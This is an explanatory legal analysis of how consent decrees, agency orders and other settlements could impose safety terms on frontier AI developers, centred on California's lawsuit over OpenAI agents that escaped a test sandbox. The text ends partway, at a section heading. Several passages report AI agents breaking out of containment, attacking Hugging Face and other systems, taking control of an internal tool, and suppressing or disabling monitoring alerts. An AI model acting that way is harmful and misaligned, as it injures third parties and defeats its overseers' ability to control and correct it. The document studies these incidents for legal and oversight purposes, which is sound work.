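# Whether consent decrees and negotiated settlements can govern frontier AI developers

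## What consent decrees and other negotiated obligations are

A consent decree, also called a consent judgment, is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. The government and a company negotiate the terms, and a judge approves them. The judge can then punish a breach as contempt of court. Governments use several related instruments for the same purpose, in which the company's duties also come from its own consent: orders that an agency issues by agreement, signed contracts, commitments under European law, and public pledges.

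Authorities have for decades used these instruments on large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Twitter. They now matter for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI accepted safety terms in a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California in October 2025. California sued the company in November 2026 over AI agents that escaped a test environment, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The lawsuit and the investigations could each end in a settlement, and the settlement's legal form would largely determine how effective its safety terms are.

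### From investigation to agreement

The FTC's procedure is a good guide to the usual sequence. Investigations generally begin in private. According to the FTC (2025), its main tool in a consumer protection investigation is the civil investigative demand, which can require a company to hand over documents, give testimony and answer written questions. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they may issue a complaint. If the company contests it, the case goes to trial before an administrative law judge. The decision can then be appealed to the commissioners and, if the company still objects, to the federal courts.

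Most of the bargaining happens before the FTC issues its complaint, because the agency's ordinary consent procedure closes at that point (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). The two sides therefore negotiate the proposed complaint and the proposed order together. The company must admit the facts that give the agency jurisdiction and give up its right to challenge the order in court. It does not have to admit that it broke the law, and the agreement may state expressly that signing is no admission. A court may use the complaint to interpret the order, so the complaint's wording still matters after the company signs. Side letters and informal understandings cannot change the order's terms, so a safety assurance that the company gave only in a meeting is not part of the order.

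The commissioners then publish the papers, normally for 30 days of public comment. Afterwards they either make the order final or withdraw their acceptance. The company has 60 days from service of the order to file a signed report on how it is complying, unless the order sets another deadline.

A case in court follows much the same path but ends before a judge. The company makes promises that run for a term of years. In return it receives a release, in which the government gives up the claims it brought and sometimes related claims. For a frontier AI developer, the wording of the release deserves as much care as the wording of the duties, because a broad release could bar a later suit over dangerous conduct that the government did not know about when it signed.

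### Why each side signs

In *Local No. 93 v. Cleveland* (1986), a case about promotions in a city fire department, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an earlier decision to explain that parties to a consent decree save the time, expense and risk of a trial, and that each gives up something it might have won. Because the parties usually want opposite things, "the decree itself cannot be said to have a purpose". It contains only as much of each side's aims as that side had the bargaining power and skill to obtain. A government that wants a developer to test its models before release should therefore write the tests into the agreement, since it cannot count on a judge to add them later based on the agreement's general aims.

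A company benefits from settling without an admission because a settled case usually produces no findings of fact, only allegations, and other people who want to sue over the same conduct must prove it themselves. The government saves staff time and money, and it may obtain terms that no judge would have ordered. The incentives are similar in Europe. An article published by the OECD attributes the success of negotiated commitments in European competition cases to the absence of a fine or a formal finding of infringement, and to the chance to craft remedies that the European Commission might lack the authority to impose.

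These incentives can make it harder to learn from safety failures. A trial over an escaped AI agent would produce sworn testimony and a court's account of what went wrong, but a settlement may produce neither unless the government bargains for disclosure.

### Five forms of agreement

The five instruments differ in who approves them, what follows a breach and who can change the terms.

| Form | Who approves it | What a breach triggers | Who can change it |
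|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | A judge | Civil contempt, and any stipulated penalties in the decree | The judge, in some circumstances over one side's objection |
| FTC consent order | The FTC's commissioners, normally after public comment | Civil penalties, which a federal court sets in a separate suit | The commissioners, if facts or law have changed or the public interest requires it |
| Contract or MOU | The signatories | A lawsuit for breach, if the text is a binding contract | The signatories, by agreement |
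| European commitments decision | The European Commission | A reopened case; in competition law, also fines and daily penalties that the Commission sets itself | The Commission, on limited grounds |
| Public pledge | The company | Bad publicity, and perhaps a claim that the pledge deceived people | The company alone |

Civil contempt is a court's finding that a party disobeyed a clear order, followed by sanctions that compel obedience or compensate for harm. A stipulated penalty is a sum the agreement sets for each defined breach.

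A decree and a contract can contain identical promises, and the parties choose between them largely because of how they are enforced. In the Cleveland case, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the arguments for a decree. Public settlements are often complicated and take years to carry out, and a court that keeps jurisdiction can interpret them as disputes come up. The government has to prove fewer facts than it would in an ordinary contract suit. The court also has more ways to enforce its own order, and a single forum hears all the disputes. An MOU has none of these advantages unless the signatories write some substitute into it, and its wording may leave it open to dispute whether it is a binding contract.

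Public pledges, such as the White House accord with AI developers, are the weakest of the five, but they can gain some legal force indirectly. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. Making a public safety promise and then ignoring it might meet that definition, but a company can reduce this risk simply by rewriting the pledge.

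### How a judge decides whether to enter a decree

A judge can refuse to approve a settlement that the parties have negotiated. In August 2026, 29 states and Meta asked a federal court in California to approve a settlement of claims about young users. Their filing, the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), sets out the test the court applies. The judgment must be fair, reasonable and equitable, and it must not violate the law or public policy. The court considers both how the parties reached the deal (procedural fairness) and what the deal contains (substantive fairness).

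The procedural half is easy to satisfy when both sides have good lawyers. Courts presume a decree is valid if it came out of arm's-length negotiation. The states and Meta could point to more than two years of settlement talks, with technical experts on all sides, and to litigation that had reached the start of trial. Thirty-four months passed between the states' complaint and the request for approval, and a frontier AI developer can release several models in that time.

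Under the approval test, the judge checks for collusion and illegality but need not find that the terms are the best available or that they will work. Since both parties want approval, the judge may hear no opposing argument, and on a subject such as the containment of AI agents would have little information beyond the parties' own account. A state that wants closer scrutiny could submit independent technical evidence with the proposed decree, though the test does not require it.

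*Local No. 93 v. Cleveland* sets the outer limits of what a decree may contain. The Vanguards, an association of minority firefighters, had accused the city of discrimination in promotions, and the two sides settled the case with a four-year plan that set racial targets for promotion. The firefighters' union, Local 93, objected that the federal civil rights statute barred any court order benefiting people who had not themselves suffered discrimination, and that a judge could not enter by consent what he had no power to order after a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the obligations in a decree come from the parties' agreement, so the statute's limit on what courts may impose did not apply. A decree may therefore give broader relief than the government could have won at trial.

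The Court required a decree to resolve a dispute within the jurisdiction of the court that enters it, fall "within the general scope of the case made by the pleadings", and further the objectives of the law behind the complaint. The parties cannot agree to do something illegal, impose duties on anyone who has not consented, or dispose of an outsider's claims. The union had a right to present evidence and have its objections heard, but it could not block the decree by withholding its consent.

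This ruling both expands and limits the AI safety terms a decree can include. Suppose a state accuses a developer of misleading customers about how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities. A decree could require outside testing before every release, even if no judge would have ordered that much after a trial, because the testing is plainly connected to the charge. If the complaint concerned only the handling of customers' personal data, a term on the containment of AI agents would be much harder to justify. A government that wants particular safety terms therefore needs to write a complaint that supports them. Even then, the decree would not bind the developer's competitors or any cloud provider that did not sign it.

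### Why an FTC order creates exposure to penalties

An FTC consent order may require no payment, but it exposes the company to civil penalties for violating the order for as long as it lasts. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in general terms, but the agency generally cannot obtain a fine from a company that breaks this ban for the first time. Under the *Federal Trade Commission Act* (U.S. Congress, 2020 text), a company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation. The statute sets the maximum penalty at $10,000 per violation. The inflation-adjusted maximum is $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

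The government therefore gets an order in the first case and money in the second. To get the money, it has to show that the company violated the order, but it does not have to prove again that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. This matters a great deal for safety terms, because many would be process obligations, meaning duties to follow a procedure such as testing before release. Skipping a test may break no general law, but once a final order requires the test, skipping it can cost the company up to $53,088 a day.

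One continuing violation that lasted a whole year would cost at most about $19.4 million, which is still a small amount for a large company. The penalty would be much larger only if the government could count many separate violations, and breaching a term that requires one safety program may count as only one.

Because the FTC could not fine first-time violators, for many years it sued directly in federal court under section 13(b) of the Act, which allows injunctions, and asked the judge to order refunds as well. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2021. According to the syllabus in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, who ran payday lending companies, to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed, holding that section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not restitution or surrender of profits.

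The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency must first obtain a cease-and-desist order in its own proceeding. It must then bring a second suit within three years of the violation and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that honestly overestimated its own safeguards would probably not have to pay refunds this way. The ruling left penalties for breaking consent orders intact, which made those orders more important to the agency.

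The rule about first breaches has exceptions. Some statutes, including the one on children's online privacy, carry penalties for a first breach, as do the FTC's formal rules against particular practices. The U.S. Congress also let the FTC seek penalties from companies that knew the agency had already found the same practice unlawful in a final order against someone else. This power does not extend to consent orders, so when the FTC settles with one AI developer, it gives up the chance to use the resulting order to seek penalties from others.

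### Binding commitments in Europe

The European Commission can accept a company's promises and close the case without finding an infringement, much as the FTC does, but it can impose heavier penalties in fewer steps. Under the EU's competition regulation, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2009), a company that intentionally or negligently breaks a binding commitment faces a fine of up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year. To force compliance, the Commission can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $1 billion and the maximum daily payment about $1.4 million. The Commission sets these sums itself after hearing the company, and the European courts can review them later, whereas the FTC needs a federal court to impose any penalty.

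The EU's AI Act contains a similar mechanism. Under *Article 93*, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk can offer measures to reduce that risk during a "structured dialogue" with the European Commission, which can make the offer binding. An amendment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Article 75b*, has since added a fuller procedure for other proceedings under the Act. It allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models, to reopen a case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete or misleading information. The office must reject an offer that it considers unable to ensure effective compliance. The ordinary test for approving a consent decree places no equivalent duty on an American judge.

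### Five questions for judging an agreement

Anyone designing a safety agreement with an AI developer, or judging whether one is working, can ask the same five questions about any of these instruments.

1. Can it bind the company? A decree or an FTC order plainly can. With an MOU the answer depends on the wording, and a pledge lasts only as long as the company keeps it in place.
2. Can someone outside the company check compliance? Under the FTC's rules the company reports on itself, in writing. That may be too little when the relevant facts sit inside unreleased models and internal test records.
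3. Can the government enforce it in time? A penalty that arrives two years after a dangerous release may deter the next one, but it does nothing about the first.
4. Will it last? The term may expire, officials may lose interest, and the conditions for changing the agreement may be loose enough to empty it early.
5. Does it cover the risk? The scope of the original complaint limits what a decree can contain, and the duties reach only those who signed. A danger that comes from a different developer, or from a use of AI that nobody mentioned in the negotiations, stays outside.

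## Finding a legal claim that reaches AI safety

A government needs a legal claim to settle, and its choice of claim limits the settlement's terms because a consent decree must stay within the general scope of the complaint. American law has few rules written for frontier AI, so officials who want safety terms from a developer mostly start from older law on deception, unfair business practices, public nuisance and charities. California's lawsuit *People v. OpenAI* tests whether that older law covers AI agents that escape during a company's own research.

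### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, without some of the safeguards its public products have. The agents should have stayed inside a sandbox, a test environment sealed off from the internet.

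The most detailed public chronology comes from a separate lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST drew much of it from OpenAI's own technical report and from a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The later dates come from news coverage.

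- **May 26:** By this date agents have found a way out to the internet.
- **June 26:** Agents take administrator control of an internal software tool.
- **July 5:** OpenAI takes the compromised tool offline.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumes the tests.
- **July 10 and 11:** Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and obtain confidential information.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announces the incident.
- **August 26:** OpenAI and METR publish their reports.
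- **September 30:** California's attorney general (AG), Rob Bonta, serves a subpoena on OpenAI.
- **November 16:** Bonta sues.

According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and carried out roughly 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days.

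The weeks before the attack may matter more to a court than the attack itself. According to LASST's dates, agents had a route to the internet for about six weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days after shutting down a tool that the agents had taken over. These dates make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the attack was an accident it had no warning of, although the state would still have to show what OpenAI's staff knew at each point.

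### What California alleges and how OpenAI replies

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names as defendants OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the state's nuisance law.

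Bonta's factual case has three main parts. He alleges first that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

He also alleges a pattern. The complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held health information and on OpenAI's own internal systems. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted to the AG's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control and a severity rating for each case. OpenAI says that most of the cases it has identified were low in severity and had little or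 no impact.

The third part concerns the investigation itself. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI disputes this. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had engaged constructively with the AG's office and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. A judge could settle much of this dispute by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

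The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the surrender of profits from the practices it challenges, and civil penalties, which Headwaters Wire puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Public reports up to November 23 mention no settlement talks. Bonta was still pressing the case on November 22, when he wrote in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

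OpenAI's main public reply is that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Some evidence supports this. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) relays a BBC report that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar attacks by their models. Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cited several incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

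If no developer knows how to contain such agents reliably, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's precautions unreasonable. But a hazard known across the industry is also foreseeable, and Bonta's case depends heavily on foreseeability. This defense also does not answer the charge of false assurances, since a company that cannot contain its models can still avoid claiming that it does.

### Five kinds of claim

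California chose two of the claims below. The table gives the general position in American law, with California's rules where states differ.

| Claim | What the government must show | Who can sue | What a court can order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | A statement or practice likely to mislead people | The FTC, state AGs and, in California, some local prosecutors and anyone who lost money or property | An injunction, sometimes refunds, and civil penalties under many state laws | The company may be able to comply by changing its statements |
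| Unfairness | Under the federal test, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | The same | The same | People hurt by an escaped agent may not be the developer's consumers |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | State and local governments, and private people who suffered a special injury | An order to end the hazard or pay for ending it | Courts disagree on how far it extends beyond land and local hazards |
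| Breach of charitable duty | Use of a nonprofit's assets or powers against its charitable purpose | Chiefly the state AG | Removal of directors, recovery of assets, limits on transactions | It reaches only developers with a charity in their structure |
| Breach of a frontier AI statute | Violation of a specific duty, such as publishing a safety framework | The AG, in California | Civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California | The duties are only as broad as the legislature made them |

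The main objection to California's case concerns the first three rows. Hugging Face was not a customer whom OpenAI tricked into buying something. The attack grew out of OpenAI's internal research on unreleased models and damaged another company's computers. On this view, the harm is neither consumer deception nor the kind of nuisance that courts have traditionally stopped, and the state is stretching old law to regulate AI research. The strength of the objection varies by claim.

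### Deception: safety promises as evidence

It is weakest against the deception claim. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a public prosecutor has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone relied on it or lost money. So the company whose servers OpenAI's agents attacked need not be among those who heard OpenAI's assurances. The attack would be evidence that the assurances were false.

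The state would still need a statement definite enough to be false, so specific commitments are the best basis for a deception claim. A promise of continuous monitoring is a claim of fact that a court can compare with logs and staffing records, whereas "We take safety seriously" is close to an opinion. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. The framework is OpenAI's published account of which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will then apply.

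OpenAI could respond that its customers did not care how it contained unreleased models. That may often be true of people choosing a chatbot. It is less plausible for a bank deciding whether to let OpenAI's agents work inside its systems, so a state would benefit from finding such customers before trial.

The remedy is the harder problem, because a developer that promises continuous monitoring and does not provide it could correct the deception by deleting the promise. A judge who has found deception may order more than a correction, and the parties can agree to much more in a settlement, but the company will argue that honest disclosure is enough. Repeated deception cases could also push developers to write vaguer safety frameworks. Laws that require developers to publish a framework, such as California's SB 53, partly prevent this.

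Lawsuits can discourage disclosure in a second way, by using a company's own reports as evidence against it. Boone reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's announcement in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. LASST built its timeline largely from OpenAI's report. If every candid report becomes an exhibit, company lawyers will advise publishing less. A settlement can reduce this danger by requiring incident reports and treating a reported failure more leniently than a concealed one.

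### Unfair and unlawful practices

An unfairness claim depends on conduct, so a developer cannot cure an unfair practice by rewriting a promise. Under the federal test, the government must show that a practice has substantially injured consumers or is likely to, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits to them or to competition do not outweigh it. California courts have used several tests for unfairness, including one modeled on the federal standard, and have not settled which applies in consumer cases.

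The closest precedent is *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a data security case. Hackers had repeatedly broken into the computers of Wyndham, a hotel group, and stolen guests' payment card data. Wyndham argued that the FTC could not treat weak security as unfair. A federal appeals court disagreed, and held that a company generally does not escape liability for foreseeable harm just because someone else caused it more directly. OpenAI's position is worse in one respect, because its tests led to the damage without an outside criminal's involvement.

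But Wyndham's victims were its own guests, who had trusted it with their data, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests. The state would have to argue that Hugging Face, or the people whose information it held, count as consumers under the law. The state could fairly add that outsiders cannot avoid the injury because they do not know the tests are taking place. Whether the benefits of the tests outweigh the injury would be more contested. OpenAI could say that it tests models for dangerous abilities to make them safe, and a court may be reluctant to discourage such tests. In a careful complaint, the state would accept the value of the tests and challenge the decision to run them in a sandbox that agents had already escaped.

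*Wyndham* also shows how a claim can limit a settlement. The company settled a few months after the ruling and agreed to a security program with regular audits for 20 years. The program focused on payment card data, the subject of the FTC's case. A settlement over an escaped agent could easily be just as narrow, covering, for example, cyberattack tests but not tests of agents that do AI research.

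California's statute also bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff sue over a violation of another law. LASST relies on the state's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. It combines this with a new section of the Civil Code that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

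The new section removes one defense, but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and running a badly sealed test is quite different from knowingly entering Hugging Face's servers. The section also refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", while the main victim here is not suing. LASST says its own injury is the dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports that theory. It accepted that diverted staff time can give an organization the right to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The AG does not need to show such an injury and can collect civil penalties, which private plaintiffs cannot, so the state is the stronger party to negotiate a settlement.

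### What the FTC investigation can lead to

The federal government is also investigating AI companies on the same two grounds, deception and unfairness. The FTC confirmed in late September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and it issued formal demands on October 14. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, says the investigation concerns potential dangers to consumers' digital security.

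The FTC could close the investigation without action, negotiate consent orders, or issue complaints and litigate. A consent order here, like the FTC's others, would probably be useful mainly because a later breach could bring penalties.

An investigation of several companies has an advantage over California's lawsuit because the FTC could seek similar terms from each of them, so none could complain that it alone had to slow down. Each company would still have to agree to its own order or lose its own case. The FTC's focus on consumers is a drawback. It readily supports terms on the security of products and personal data, but to justify terms on the containment of unreleased models, the agency would have to show how failures inside a laboratory reach ordinary users, and the Hugging Face attack is its most obvious evidence.

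### Public nuisance: lead paint and opioids

Nuisance law comes closest to addressing the harm that California fears. It covers hazards to the community, requires neither a sale nor a false statement, and lets a judge order the responsible party to remove the hazard. California defines a public nuisance as one that affects an entire community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The classic cases involve blocked roads, foul smells and pollution, and companies have long argued that the doctrine should stay close to such cases. Courts responded to this argument differently in two appeals.

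In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten California cities and counties sued three companies over lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted for home interiors decades earlier. The companies argued that they did not control the houses and that the paint was each owner's problem. The California Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment against them. It held that a company is liable if it helped create the nuisance, even if it no longer controls the property, and it found enough evidence that these companies had promoted the paint knowing that it endangered children. It also treated children's safety in their homes as an interest of the whole community. The court limited the remedy to houses built before 1951 because the evidence did not connect the companies' promotion to later ones.

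Oklahoma's Supreme Court, by contrast, reversed a public nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. A trial judge had ordered the company to pay $465 million toward ending the state's opioid crisis because its misleading marketing of painkillers had created a public nuisance. The justices reasoned that selling a lawful product did not violate a right shared by the public, that the company could not control its drugs after selling them, and that the state's theory could make manufacturers liable without limit. In their view, nuisance law was for discrete local problems, and broad policy questions belonged to the legislature.

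*ConAgra* binds California trial courts, including the San Francisco court hearing the OpenAI case, while the Oklahoma ruling does not. But an intermediate court decided *ConAgra*, and the California Supreme Court could take a narrower view. OpenAI's facts are therefore worth comparing with the reasoning in both rulings.

California has a better case on control against OpenAI than the plaintiffs had against the paint makers or the drug companies, which had sold their products to other people. OpenAI ran its agents on its own systems and could have stopped the tests at any time, so one of the Oklahoma court's main objections does not apply. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment. If the state proves this, it satisfies the knowledge requirement, which mattered most in *ConAgra*.

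The public right is harder to establish. Hugging Face's servers are private property, and a break-in at one company looks like an injury to that company. Lead paint also stayed on the walls, whereas this attack ended within days. California would have to argue that the nuisance is the testing program itself, which threatens everyone with an internet connection for as long as it continues. This argument has old support, since courts have treated the storage of explosives near homes as a nuisance before anything blew up. But a judge will want evidence that another escape is likely, and the most important evidence is the alleged 80 losses of control. If most of them were trivial, the state's claim of a continuing danger becomes much weaker.

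The complaint asserts that any service relying on a computer system or internet connection could be at risk. Alleging such a broad danger makes it easier for California to show that the public is affected, but it also makes the case more like the kind of policy problem that the Oklahoma court left to legislators. A narrower claim about cyberattack tests run in a sandbox with known holes would be easier to defend and would support narrower terms.

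So the objection fails as a general rule in California, but it is a serious problem for the nuisance claim. The deception claim is more likely to win a judgment, while the nuisance claim better supports terms on containment, so California's decision to plead both makes sense.

### Charity law and frontier AI statutes

Charity law avoids the objection because the legal question is whether a nonprofit is serving its stated purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to develop AI safely, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it needed California's cooperation. The state investigated and negotiated for a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), and obtained concessions on safety as well as on charitable assets.

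That leverage depended on timing, since OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction that the state could obstruct. It also rested largely with the attorney general. Outsiders who believe a charity has strayed from its purpose usually have to persuade that official to act, as the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* sought to do. This claim cannot reach a developer with no charity in its structure.

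A breach of a frontier AI statute should be the easiest claim to explain to a judge, because the legislature has already established the duty. By itself, the claim may provide only modest leverage, since a $1 million penalty is small for a company that can spend far more than that on training one model. The statute may be more useful when a state combines it with another claim, such as one alleging that the breach makes a business practice "unlawful".

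### What makes a developer prefer terms to trial

A weaker legal claim leads to weaker settlement terms, because a company compares the cost of the proposed terms with what it expects to lose by going to trial. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company sees a 20% chance of losing, that losing would cost it $1 billion, and that the trial would cost $50 million. It should accept terms that cost up to $250 million. If its lawyers lower the chance of losing to 5%, that limit falls to $100 million.

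In California's case, the penalty with two defendants is up to $5,000 per violation, so the total could be trivial or enormous depending on how a judge counts violations.

| If the judge counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each admitted loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each hostile action against Hugging Face | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each person who received a misleading assurance, assuming one million people | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

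The last row is the one most likely to worry a company with many users, and it depends on the deception claim. California courts have calculated penalties this way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A judge has discretion over both the number of violations and the penalty for each, so $5 billion is a maximum under one assumption, not a forecast.

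Other pressures may matter more than money to a frontier AI developer. A trial would give the state access to internal messages and test records about unreleased models, and would put senior staff under oath. Findings against OpenAI could help other plaintiffs. Boone counts at least eight states that had already sued over harm from ChatGPT, and Oregon sued the company over child safety in November 2026. Florida's suit, filed in June, names chief executive Sam Altman personally and alleges negligence, deceptive practices and nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

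The threat of delay may be the strongest pressure on OpenAI to settle. In September, Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI could have a strong reason to avoid even a small chance of such an order, because competitors would keep working while it waited. But its lawyers will know that judges rarely grant such a drastic order before trial on an untested legal theory.

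A doubtful claim can still produce a settlement. Before the Oklahoma opioid trial, Purdue Pharma agreed to pay $270 million and Teva $85 million. Johnson & Johnson refused to settle and lost at trial, but it won on appeal and paid nothing on that judgment. Purdue and Teva had paid to avoid a risk that turned out to be smaller than it looked. A state with an untested theory therefore has a reason to settle before an appeals court rules, while a developer confident in its appeal has a reason to wait. Waiting can mean years of litigation. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million, down from the trial judge's original award of $1.15 billion.

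A weak legal claim limits the safety terms a state can obtain, as well as the payment. Sending the state a quarterly report would burden a developer very little. A rule that an outside body must approve each test of a dangerous model could delay the developer's most important work, so the developer will resist it unless it fears losing in court. A weak case will therefore probably end in a payment, a promise to continue existing practices, and a broad release of the state's claims. OpenAI says that since the Hugging Face attack it has strengthened safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. Putting those steps into a decree would have some value, because OpenAI could no longer drop them at will. But California should not give up much for them, and before signing it should list what the company already does and check which proposed terms go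 further.

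## Writing safety terms a court can enforce

A settlement has to state the developer's duties explicitly and clearly, because American courts read its terms strictly. They will not add a duty the parties left out, and they may refuse to enforce one that is too vague to obey. The federal government has lost a case under each rule, the first involving a meatpacker and the second a medical laboratory.

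### What the text leaves out

In 1920 the US government accused the country's five largest meatpackers, including Armour, of trying to monopolize much of the food supply. The companies settled the same day, under a decree that barred them from dealing in a long list of groceries and from owning any interest in a firm that did. About fifty years later Greyhound, a bus company with food businesses of its own, bought a majority of Armour's stock. The government objected, arguing that the decree's purpose was to keep meatpacking and the grocery trade apart.

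The Supreme Court ruled for Greyhound by four votes to three. In *United States v. Armour & Co*, Marshall (1971) read the decree as barring Armour from owning a grocery business, but not as barring a grocery business from owning Armour. The drafters could have closed this gap, since they had bound the companies' "successors and assigns" in one paragraph but left those words out of the paragraph on controlling shareholders. Marshall accepted that the government's argument might have persuaded a court writing an order after a trial, or one asked by the government to modify the decree. But a company that settles gives up its right to a trial in return for particular terms, so "the scope of a consent decree must be discerned within its four corners", meaning from the document itself.

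A safety decree could fail in the same way. One that covers models "trained by OpenAI" may miss a model that a partner trains and OpenAI then runs. Drafters should define covered models by who controls them as well as who trained them. Since a decree cannot bind a company that has not consented to it, it should also bar the developer from transferring a covered model to anyone who has not signed it.

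### Why a court struck down an order for reasonable security

LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. In about 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. Other LimeWire users could then download anything in the manager's documents folder. One 1,718-page file there held personal information on 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

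The FTC's 2013 complaint went well beyond LimeWire. It alleged that general weaknesses in LabMD's security, such as poor staff training and outdated software, together amounted to an unfair practice. An administrative law judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not shown that the weaknesses caused or were likely to cause substantial injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards appropriate to its size and activities. The order was to last at least 20 years.

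A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2018. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) illustrated the problem with a hypothetical contempt hearing. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's program is not reasonably designed because it lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The judge cannot determine from the order which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, as contempt requires. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, and the court would be managing the company's security. Tjoflat held that orders must be just as precise when the FTC seeks civil penalties, because punishing a company under an order it could not understand may deny it due process.

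The court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security was unfair. As Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* pointed out, the ruling did not change the FTC's authority over data security. Tjoflat suggested that an order telling LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs might have worked if the complaint had been limited to LimeWire.

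The LabMD ruling binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so a judge in California could disagree. LabMD also appealed its order, while a company that settles normally gives up its right to appeal. But if the government later accuses that company of a breach, the company can still argue that the order did not clearly forbid what it did. A company could make this argument about a decree that required "adequate safeguards" for AI agents. Experts would probably disagree more about those safeguards than they did about LabMD's, because AI containment has fewer settled standards than ordinary computer security.

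### How the FTC rewrote its orders

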